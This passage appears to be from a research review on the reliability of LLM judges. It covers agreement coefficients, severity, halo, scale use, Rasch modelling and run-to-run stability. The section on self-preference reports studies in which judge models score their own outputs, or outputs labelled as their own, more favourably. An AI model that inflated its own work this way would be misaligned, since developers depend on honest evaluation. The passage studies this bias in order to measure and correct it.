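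*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows how strongly variation in response quality can affect a reliability coefficient. The study uses KR-20, which measures whether the yes/no elements of a checklist, as scored by one judge, rank responses consistently. KR-20 doesn't measure agreement between judges, but like alpha, it rises as the responses become more varied in quality.

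Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the study's constructed answers against checklists of ten elements each. KR-20 was 0.522 on its verdicts and 0.523 on the gold verdicts, which contained no errors. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so 0.522 is not evidence that the judge was mediocre.

Those two numbers were close partly by luck. Independent errors at the judge's actual rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but the errors clustered within questions and responses, which raised it again. The usable verdicts came from only 13 questions, so the data are compatible with a difference of about 0.07 in either direction.

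The study's simulation is better evidence. It kept the judge's error rate at the measured 4.72% and varied only how much the responses differed in quality. As those differences grew, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68. Raising the error rate from 0 to 5% on the most varied set of responses lowered the coefficient by only 0.04. A judge with a 20% error rate on that set got 0.457, and a judge with half that error rate on a less varied set got 0.451. Comparing coefficients from different sets of items therefore can't show which judge is better.

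The study recommends reporting the spread of the items next to any reliability coefficient, for example as the standard deviation of the gold scores. In its own set of answers, that was 2.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. The spread is hard to establish without gold labels, since judges' scores may bunch together either because the items are alike or because the judges avoid most of the scale. One check is to add some obviously terrible and obviously excellent answers. If alpha rises sharply, the judges can recognise large differences in quality, and the original items probably differed too little. If it stays near zero, the low agreement isn't explained by the items being too similar.

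The same judges can have very different alphas on different tasks. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which evaluates whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had an overall alpha of 0.797. For individual behaviours, their alpha ranged from 0.627 for encouraging learning to 0.927 for deferring important decisions. An alpha for these two judges therefore means little unless it is reported with what they were judging.

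### One dominant category

When nearly every item belongs in one category, two judges will agree most of the time even if they can't recognise the exceptions. In the table, each judge passes 19 of 20 answers and fails a different one, so they agree on 18. The pooled labels are 38 passes and 2 fails, so two drawn at random would differ 9.7% of the time. The judges differ 10% of the time, which makes alpha slightly negative. If both had failed the same answer, alpha would be 1.

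Young and Moody ran into this problem on a large scale. They collected 6,675 prompts that researchers use to test whether coding models refuse malicious requests. Five judges from different companies labelled each prompt as a request for working code or a request for information. Over the whole collection, Fleiss's kappa was 0.767, but the results for the individual sources look very different:

| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Majority label "code" | Raw agreement | Kappa |
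|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 1,993 | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 | 160 | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 702 | 0.839 | 0.664 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 971 | 0.901 | 0.768 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 123 | 0.963 | 0.910 |

Raw agreement here is the share of judge pairs that gave a prompt the same label, averaged over the prompts. It is slightly higher for RedCode than for CySecBench, yet RedCode's kappa is negative and CySecBench's is 0.664. The same judges labeled both sets of prompts, using the same instructions.

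On RedCode, all five judges chose "code" for 100 prompts, and exactly one judge dissented on each of the other 60, so 60 of the 800 labels (7.5%) were dissents. Two labels drawn at random would match 86.1% of the time, while the judges' labels on the same prompt matched 85.0% of the time. Kappa is below zero because no prompt had more than one dissenter, whereas about eight would have if the 60 dissents had fallen on the prompts at random.

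Young and Moody call kappa uninformative for the four skewed sources and report raw agreement beside it. This is sensible, but a kappa near zero does mean here that the judges gave no sign of being able to agree on exceptions. That hardly matters with RedCode, because there may be no exceptions to find. It would matter for a safety filter, which has to catch the rare harmful response. A developer who gets a kappa near zero on mostly harmless responses would need to test the judges on a set with many more harmful ones.

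Raw agreement alone is just as easy to misread. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that two raters that each use the same label 95% of the time would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly below chance. For the same reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can greatly overstate the consistency of safety judges. Reporting both raw agreement and the coefficient is the best protection, since together they distinguish judges that almost never differ from judges that often do.

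### Different rankings

If alpha and rank correlation are both low, severity can't be the main problem. This was the case in all five of *MÖVE*'s comparisons of its three judges:

| What the judges scored | Alpha | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness of answers | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Factual correctness of summaries | 0.547 | 0.536 |
| Topic match | 0.549 | 0.574 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.510 | 0.550 |
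| Noise sensitivity | 0.421 | 0.430 |

Noise wasn't the main cause either. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same samples ten times, the standard deviation across its runs was about 0.04 to 0.05. The standard deviation across the three judges was 0.10 to 0.22, two to four times as large.

Some of the samples on which the judges disagreed most suggest how they came to rank answers differently. When scoring faithfulness, GPT-4o Mini required the source to state a causal link explicitly, and marked down even answers that matched the reference exactly. Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that a reader could infer. A rule like GPT-4o Mini's lowers an answer's score only if the answer relies on inference, so it changes the ranking as well as the average. GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score on 90% of the faithfulness samples, and much of this harshness would count as interaction in the score model.

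Low agreement may also reflect items of similar quality. Comparing alpha with rank correlation doesn't rule this out, because similar quality lowers both coefficients. For faithfulness, GPT-4o Mini's scores averaged 0.823 and Mistral Large 3's averaged 0.898, so many samples may have been good, with little difference between them to rank. The judges' criteria do differ, but the alpha of 0.510 may make that difference look larger than it would on more varied samples.

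Human experts can agree even less. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight factors, using five-point scales. They had a detailed rubric and had practised together for 90 minutes. Alpha ranged from −0.203, for how well a response handled boundaries and disclaimers, to 0.209. The researchers take the negative value to show that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low.

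Their other results suggest a different explanation. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, with an average of 2.13, while another averaged 3.82. The ICC for absolute agreement was low but positive, at 0.087, so the ratings tended slightly to rise and fall together. Applying the formulas above to the two coefficients, we estimate that severity accounted for roughly 70% of the variance, and that subtracting each psychiatrist's average would raise alpha from −0.20 to about 0.3. These estimates are approximate, because the researchers chose alpha for its suitability to ordinal data and may not have used squared differences. They suggest that severity made the coefficient negative, but that agreement would have been poor even without it.

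The offset also reflected a disagreement about what chatbots owe their users. In an interview, the strictest psychiatrist said that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. The most lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Almost no response met the stricter standard, so the gap between their grades was nearly constant. A difference in severity can therefore come from a substantive disagreement, and subtracting the averages would remove the gap without settling who was right.

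These psychiatrists had an unusually hard task. *MÖVE* gives 0.4 to 0.7 as the typical alpha for human annotators making subjective judgments about text, such as whether a summary is faithful. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite coefficients of 0.413 and 0.713 for the experts' first and second rounds of scoring on SummEval, a set of news summaries. An alpha near zero is therefore low for human annotators, but humans can produce one too.

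### What 0.042 leaves open

An alpha of 0.042 means that the observed disagreement among Nasser's judges was 96% as large as the disagreement expected by chance. Two scores for the same item were, on average, only slightly closer than two scores picked at random. A developer who replaced one judge with another could therefore expect quite different scores, though the reason for the disagreement can't be determined from alpha alone.

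The table below shows three invented panels of nine judges, each with an alpha of about 0.04. A panel's average score varies across items, and the last column shows what share of that variance reflects the judges' shared ranking.

| Panel | Item variance | Severity variance | Residual variance | Alpha after subtracting each judge's average | Shared part of the panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
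| Identical rankings, different severity | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Items of similar quality | 0.21 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 0.12 | 56% |
| No difference in severity | 0.10 | 0 | 2.28 | 0.04 | 28% |

In the panel with identical rankings, the standard deviation of the judges' averages must be two and a half times that of item quality. That is a large spread, but it is possible if the items are similar in quality. On a five-point scale, some judges would have to average close to 2 and others above 4.

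The panel with similar items uses the severity and residual variances that Zhu and colleagues measured for one model's answers on MT-Bench. The variance between questions there was 1.53, which would give nine such judges an alpha of about 0.37. Reducing the variance between questions to 0.21 without changing the judges lowers alpha to 0.04.

In the panel without severity differences, the residual could be noise or stable differences in what the judges value. If it were mostly noise, the judges would fail to repeat their own scores, but Nasser describes them as self-consistent. Stable differences would then be the more likely explanation, provided the items differ in quality. If they don't, a stable preference for even a trivial feature could dominate the scores.

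The classifier's accuracy can't be used to choose between these explanations, because severity alone can make a judge recognisable. The negative alphas on two rubric dimensions don't settle the question either. Nasser correctly describes these as cases where judges "disagree more than random noise would predict", but with nine judges and no other systematic pattern, alpha is negative whenever the variance in severity is more than nine times the variance in item quality. If the items barely differ on a dimension, ordinary differences in severity are enough.

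How one should use the panel depends on why the coefficient is near zero. Nasser concludes that averaging the judges yields "a synthetic verdict that corresponds to no judge's actual values". If the judges differ only in severity, the average ranks the items exactly as each of the nine does, and only its level is arbitrary. If they rank the items differently, 28% of the variance in the average reflects a ranking they share, and most of the rest depends on which nine judges the developer happened to pick.

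## In what ways do judges differ, and by how much?

Finding out why judges disagree requires measuring their habits separately. Sunkavalli did this for essay marking in August 2026 in a preregistered audit, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection began. The twelve judges, from four providers, scored the 977 Brazilian practice essays described earlier, but only eleven scored the 1,400 English essays because one provider withdrew its judge partway through. Each judge scored each essay three times. The Brazilian essays, written in Portuguese, are marked out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five competencies, and each has a single human score from the website where the student submitted it. Each English essay has independent marks from two trained people.

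### Severity

The table shows the results for the Portuguese essays. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the human score.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 |
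| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

The most lenient judge's average score is 219 points higher than the harshest judge's, a gap of more than a fifth of the scale, while all twelve correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but their average scores differ by 149 points. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation, yet its typical error is 51 points larger than Llama 4 Maverick's.

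Correlation ignores a constant offset, as in the kettle example, because its formula removes each judge's average before comparing anything:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

If a judge takes 100 points off every essay, its correlation doesn't change, because each score *x* and the average fall by the same amount. The correlation also stays the same if the judge squeezes all its scores into half the range, keeping them in proportion, because the calculation divides by the spread.

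On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and the most lenient judge was 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the essay set. The average marks of the two trained people differed by about 1%. The extremes of eleven judges will be further apart than two raters, so comparing standard deviations is fairer. By that measure, the judges' severities were still 8 to 15 times as spread out as the two people's. All eleven judges were harsher than the people on all four sets.

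A judge's severity also depends on what it is marking, so language models cannot be described as harsh or lenient in general. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge in Portuguese, but it was harsher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, the study of merchants' business risk, five judges were too generous, scoring on average 0.46 points higher than 26 payment-industry experts on a ten-point scale. In Sachdeva and Boudol's hate-speech study, by contrast, all nine models were readier than the median human rater to find a comment hateful.

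Differences in severity between judges may almost disappear when the answer is fixed. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that differences between judges contributed only 0.2% of score variance when they graded exam answers against a rubric built from the official solutions, compared with 16.7% in Sunkavalli's audit. Sunkavalli's judges graded essays, which have no official solution. They also had very little room to explain a score before giving it, so the audit's figures may not apply to judges that reason first.

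### How much of the disagreement is severity?

The earlier estimates of agreement among Sunkavalli's judges, about 0.60 with severity counted as error and 0.72 without it, come from these variances for the Portuguese essays:

| Source of variance | Variance |
|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 |
| Essay within topic | 13,716 |
| Judge severity | 4,048 |
| Judge and topic interaction | 245 |
| Judge and essay interaction | 3,471 |
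| Repeated runs | 1,877 |

The first two rows are differences between essays that the judges have in common, 14,552 in all. Agreement between single scores is their share of the total:

$$\frac{14{,}552}{24{,}193} \approx 0.60$$

Leaving severity out removes 4,048 from the denominator:

$$\frac{14{,}552}{20{,}145} \approx 0.72$$

Two judges scoring the same essay once each typically differ by √(2 × 9,641), or about 139 points, where 9,641 is the sum of the last four rows. Severity is the largest single source of disagreement here, but removing it completely would still leave a typical gap of about 106 points, more than a tenth of the scale.

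An agreement of 0.72 means that two judges' scores correlate with each other at roughly that level, well above their correlations with the human scores. This may be because the judges share errors or because the human scores are noisy. Results on the English essays suggest that noise in the human scores matters, since two trained raters correlated with each other at only 0.62 to 0.77. The best judge on each set correlated with one of those raters at 0.51 to 0.69.

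### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing average scores works well when every judge marks every item. It is misleading if one judge happened to get the weaker essays, and it treats a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale. The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems by modelling the odds of each step up the scale. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write it as

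$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = c+1)}{P(\text{score} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_j - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here θ is the quality of item *i*, and ρ is the severity of judge *j*. The difficulty δ is high for dimensions where high scores are hard to get. The threshold τ is how hard it is to move from score *c* to the next higher score. All four terms are in logits, the units of log-odds, so they can be added and subtracted.

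Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the dimension being scored has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.3. For a judge with a severity of 0.5, subtracting the difficulty, threshold and severity from the quality gives 0.5, which means odds of about 1.65 to 1 in favor of a 4 over a 3. When this judge gives the summary either a 3 or a 4, it gives a 4 about 62% of the time. For a judge with a severity of 1.5, the result is −0.5, and the judge gives a 4 about 38% of the time.

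One logit of severity lowers the score of a middling item more than that of an excellent one. On a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a dimension of zero difficulty, a judge with zero severity gives a middling item (quality 0) an average of 3.0, and a judge with a severity of 1 gives it 2.1. For an excellent item (quality 3), the averages are 4.8 and 4.5. Someone who compared these judges only on excellent items would see a gap of 0.3 points and might think they were nearly interchangeable.

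The model can also compare judges that marked different items, provided their assignments overlap enough to link them, which is why examination boards need it. This mattered less in Sunkavalli's audit, where every judge marked every essay and the model ranked the judges' severity in the same order as their raw averages did.

In such a complete design, the model adds a way to look for the other habits. The thresholds show how judges use the scale. The residuals, the differences between actual and expected scores, can reveal a halo, and an extra term can show whether a judge is unusually strict on one dimension. The basic formula gives each judge a single severity for all items and dimensions, so any departure from that has to appear in the thresholds, the residuals or the extra term.

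### Use of the scale

Two judges with the same average can use the scale very differently. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score sets of story ideas from 1 to 7 on four dimensions. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores in every dimension. Judges that do this can hardly separate good items from mediocre ones.

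On a working scale, "strongly agree" should require more hatefulness than "agree", so each threshold should be higher than the one before. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the nine models' thresholds were out of order for the survey questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide. Under the Rasch model, this means that some of the middle answers are not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well on most questions, with an alpha of 0.758 for violence, so good agreement doesn't show that judges are using all the steps of a scale as intended. Human raters didn't use all five answers properly either, so the survey's designers had already reduced these questions to two answers.

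A third possibility is compression, in which a judge scores weak work too high and strong work too low. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese results, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This looks like strong compression, but much of it could be regression to the mean. Some essays are in the top fifth because the human marker was too generous, and any second marker, human or machine, would probably score them lower.

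The English essays allowed a better test because Sunkavalli could sort them by one person's marks and compare the judges with a second person's. That way, an accidentally high mark from the first person doesn't make the judges' scores look too low. All eleven judges showed compression on two of the four essay sets. It was absent on a third and reversed on the set of long narratives, where the judges exaggerated differences in quality. So compression is real on some tasks, but the Portuguese figures overstate it by an unknown amount. Subtracting a fixed number from a judge's scores can't remove compression where it occurs.

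### Halo

A judge that gives several sub-scores may let a general impression influence all of them. This is hard to establish from the sub-scores alone, because good writers tend to be good at most things, so even perfectly accurate sub-scores would be correlated. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to remove the effect of each essay's overall quality, then measured how strongly the residuals for different competencies were correlated.

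The judges' correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The human baseline, from two sets of the English essays, was 0.15. The judges' average exceeded this baseline by slightly more than the 0.10 margin the audit had set in advance, which seemed to show that the judges have a stronger halo effect than people.

However, the judges had marked Portuguese competencies and the people had marked English traits. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English traits too and fitted one model to everybody's marks on each set. The result reversed:

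| English essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On each set, one of the two human raters had a halo at least as strong as any judge's. The human raters' figures also changed a lot depending on which marks the statistical model was fitted to. On set 7, they were between 0.00 and 0.07 when it was fitted to the human marks alone, although the human marks were identical in both fits.

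A likely explanation is that the model estimates an essay's quality from the scores of everyone in the data. With only two people, the estimate reflects much of their shared opinion of the essay. With eleven judges added, it follows the judges' consensus, and a person who liked the essay more than the judges did will have positive residuals on every trait. The apparent halo is then partly ordinary disagreement about the whole essay, which is judge-by-item interaction in the score model.

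Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and considers the question open. There is better evidence that asking for all the sub-scores at once contributes to the halo, since the halo fell by about half when six judges scored each competency in a separate call.

Judges may also separate qualities internally better than their scores suggest. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined two judges on SummEval, where experts and crowd workers rated news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The two groups differ on whether these are four qualities or one. Both judges came closer to the experts, but neither grouped the criteria quite as the experts do. The judges' fluency scores agreed with the experts' less than chance would predict. But simple classifiers trained on the judges' internal activations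 did agree with the experts, so the activations contained some information about fluency that the scores didn't reflect.

### Emphasis on particular dimensions

Cao and colleagues showed that judges give different weights to qualities such as correctness and empathy. Whether an emphasis is a fault depends on the standard used to assess the judge. The preferred responses tended to be wordier in one of their reference datasets and less wordy in another, so a judge that favours long answers would look well aligned on the first and biased on the second.

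In pointwise scoring, a judge's emphasis appears as greater severity on some dimensions than on others. Sachdeva and Boudol measured this variation by subtracting an extra term, μ, from the Rasch formula for each pairing of a judge and a survey question. A μ of zero means the judge is as strict on that question as on the rest. Across nine models and ten questions, μ differed from zero by more than chance would explain in 30 of the 90 pairings.

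All nine models were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their general severity would predict, but most were less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. From the largest disagreements, the researchers concluded that the models interpret questions about the most severe speech more literally than people do and apply the hate speech label more broadly.

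The same method can test for emphasis that isn't in any rubric. When Sachdeva and Boudol replaced the survey question with the group that a comment targeted, 82 of 126 pairings showed an effect. Every model had a lower threshold for finding hatred in comments about Muslims than its general severity implied, and most had a higher threshold for comments about gay people. Comparing the groups' average scores wouldn't have shown this, because some groups may attract more hateful comments.

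Judges and people also have trouble with different dimensions. Cong and colleagues fitted separate Rasch models to eight human raters and 17 small open language models on SummEval. They counted a rating task as hard if its scores differed from the Rasch model's predictions by more than the group's median. Consistency, meaning whether a summary's facts match the source, was hard for the judges in 75% of cases and for the people in 51%. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Even after a correction for severity, these judges would therefore be least dependable on factual accuracy, which is often the most important dimension.

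### Favour towards a judge's own outputs

If a model gives its own answer a 9 and other answers a 7, it may be favouring itself, or its answer may be better. It may also be lenient with everybody, like some of the models that graded data science projects. Self-preference is the part of the score that remains after removing the effects of the text's quality and the judge's general severity. In the score model, it is an interaction that depends on who wrote the item.

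*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* removed the first of these. Five models each wrote a set of explanations of merchants' risk levels, and then all five scored every set ten times, with and without the writers' names. The measure of bias was a judge's score for its own text minus the average of the other four judges' scores for the same text:

| Judge | Against other judges, names shown | Against other judges, names hidden | Against 26 human experts, names shown |
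|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 | +1.14 |

Two of the judges scored their own work lower than the other judges did, so models don't always favour their own work. GPT-5.1, one of the two, gave itself scores that almost exactly matched the human experts' scores, while the other judges scored it higher than the experts did.

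These figures still include each judge's general severity. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored GPT-5.1's text 0.33 points lower than the other judges did and its own text 0.31 points lower, so there is no sign that it was especially hard on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were generous to several models besides themselves. Each model also contributed only one set of explanations, so the results might not hold for another set, even though each set was scored ten times.

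Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, controlled for both quality and leniency. They used programming tasks and formatting instructions that a program can check, so they knew exactly where each output had failed. For each judge, they computed

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that it passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

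A judge that is equally lenient with everybody has a ratio of 1, even if it passes many failures in both groups. On the formatting instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but usually only slightly. On the programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio of 20 reflects only a small share of its verdicts.

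GPT-5 may fail only on difficult problems, where mistakes are hard for any judge to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems by how often all twelve judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the other three. This doesn't fully rule out difficulty as an explanation, because a problem that GPT-5 failed to solve is difficult for GPT-5 in particular, and it may miss the mistake for the same reason that it made it.

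Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to distinguish self-preference from poor judging. They had a judge compare its own inferior answer with a better one from another model, then replaced the judge's answer with an inferior answer to the same question from a third model. If the judge picks the inferior answer just as often after the swap, it is bad at judging that question and isn't favouring itself.

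Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting the control. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, but this was just 0.3 percentage points above the control. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance, which was 23.3 points above the control, still a large bias. Some models, more often the larger ones, therefore show real self-preference despite the low average. The tested models are fairly old, and most are much weaker than GPT-5.

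Chae and colleagues used newer models and removed the writing from the test. Each model chose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, and ten judges scored the selections without knowing which model had made them. The wording was the same for every model, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style, although a classifier could identify the model from its choices half the time.

In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections on the seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the judges' severity and the quality of the selections, judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.18 points. Leaving out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 reduced that average to 0.003.

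Those are the two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Such a judge will appear to favour itself if the other judges consider its selections poor, because it doesn't mark them down as the statistical model predicts. The apparent self-preference of these two judges could therefore come from how they use the scale.

Judges' scores changed when they were told who had made a selection. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had previously scored about equally and labelled them either "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. This fits the merchant-risk study, where hiding the names reduced the average bias by about a quarter. Much of the remaining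 bias may have been ordinary leniency.

Self-preference, where it occurs, can be large enough to matter. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by people, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges and subtracted the judge's average deviation. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B 10.9 points too high. Gemma's figure probably exaggerates its self-preference, since several unrelated judges also overrated it by 3 to 5 points. The two Llama models' ratios were below 1, so they were harder on their own failures than on those of unrelated models.

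### What in training causes these habits?

Researchers know much more about the size of these habits than about their causes. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* suggests that Claude's restraint may come from training in which the model criticises and revises its own answers, and GPT-5.1's from human feedback that penalised overconfidence. The study didn't test either idea, and the restraint is partly just that both models are less lenient in general.

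Sachdeva and Boudol found that more capable models tended to be less likely to label comments as hateful, with a correlation of 0.52 across 33 models. Newer training methods, more reasoning or a better grasp of nuance could all explain this. Models from the same provider often differed widely in severity, and Sunkavalli found that new versions within a family could be harsher or more lenient than the old ones. A developer's general approach to training therefore can't fully explain how severe its models are.

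The evidence on self-preference is a little more direct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identified response style and the data used in post-training, the stage that teaches a model how to respond, as factors that affect the bias and can help reduce it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was associated with a model's ability to recognise its own outputs and with the length of those outputs. It was less closely related to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which is some evidence against the idea that judges simply prefer familiar text.

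A proper test of how training affects severity, halo and use of the scale would train several copies of one model that differ only in one training stage or dataset, then have them all score the same items. These studies all compared finished models instead, which differ in size, data and training at once.

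## How stable are the tendencies across runs, prompts and model versions?

The measurements so far cover one version of each judge, with one rubric and at one temperature. A developer who has measured a judge's severity needs to know whether the figure will hold when the judge runs again, someone rewrites the rubric, or the provider replaces the model.

### Repeated runs

Running the same judge again usually changes scores much less than switching to a different judge. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had language models score chatbots' replies to people in distress from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as whether the chatbot held back unwanted advice. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each conversation twice at a temperature of 0.7, the average spread between its scores was 0.095 points. Among five judges from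 different model families, the average spread was 1.439 points, about 15 times as large. The two spreads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.050 over 2,565 scored cases), so rerunning one judge hardly helps predict where different judges would disagree.

The ratio of 15 probably exaggerates the difference. These scores are whole numbers, so an average spread of 0.095 means that most of them didn't change. If the spread is a standard deviation and every change was one point, between 13% and 19% of the scores changed. Averaging standard deviations gives such rare changes little weight. Averaging variances, as the score model does, would put the noise near 0.3 points, and the spread between judges would be five or six times the noise. The gap is still wide, although the noise figure comes from a single judge.

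In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority verdict. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.095, because it is a share of verdicts and the 0.095 is a number of points.

The pairwise format explains much of the instability. A small change in a judge's assessment of two answers barely moves a score but can reverse a verdict if the answers are close. These were very close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Most pairs had low flip rates (the medians were 4% and 6%), but eight of the 29 had flip rates above 20% for each judge.

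Suppose a judge scores two answers separately, and we treat the scores as continuous. If their long-run averages differ by *d* and each score has noise with standard deviation σ, the worse answer comes out ahead with probability

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

When the two OpenAI models scored answers one at a time, the noise was about 0.6 points. The typical gap between the scores of paired answers was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. With gaps that small, separate scoring would reverse the order of a pair about 41% and 34% of the time, compared with about 1% for a gap of 2 points. The observed flip rates were lower than 41% and 34%, at about 14%. A judge that sees both answers may notice differences that don't show in scores near the top of a ten-point scale.

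The choice of model probably matters too. Even in pointwise scoring on the same ten-point scale, the two small models' noise of 0.6 was about twice the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the higher temperature and different rubric may explain part of the difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some flips may reflect a preference for one position.

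Averages over many items are steadier than single scores. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge scored 10,000 reconstructed scientific figures three times. The standard deviation across runs was 3.0 to 3.8 points for a single task, but the average for each tested system moved by at most 0.4 points.

Averaging over more items reduces noise only if the noise differs from item to item. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) had an Opus judge grade the same slide decks twice and found that a single grading session accounted for most of each overall shift. If decks graded together share an offset, adding more decks to that session won't remove it. The evidence is weak, with only 34 pairs of grades and a session-level test that was not significant (p = 0.375).

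### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge can be very repeatable and still favour one answer position, as Norman and colleagues' results for Qwen 3 8B showed earlier. Among their 21 judges, which made about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0, Qwen had the highest test-retest reliability (0.992) and the strongest position bias. Its agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench, a benchmark of objectively right and wrong answers, was the third lowest (a kappa of 0.289).

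A steady judge can have little bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a reliability of 0.977 and departed from an even split by only 3.8 percentage points. Reliability also depends on the material. Across the 16 judges given the repeat test, it averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

Sunkavalli's essay audit shows how little repetition does for accuracy. A judge's average squared error after *k* runs is

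$$\text{MSE}_k = b^2 + v + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Here *b* is the judge's average difference from the human scores, *v* is the variance of its other stable disagreements with them, and σ² is the noise variance. Only the noise term shrinks with more runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge on the Portuguese essays, had a typical error of 243 points after three runs. If its noise was average for the panel, the error would be about 246 points with one run and about 242 with infinitely many.

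Nine of the twelve judges needed one run to reach a self-consistency of 0.80, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's typical error was at least as large as the difference between two trained human raters.

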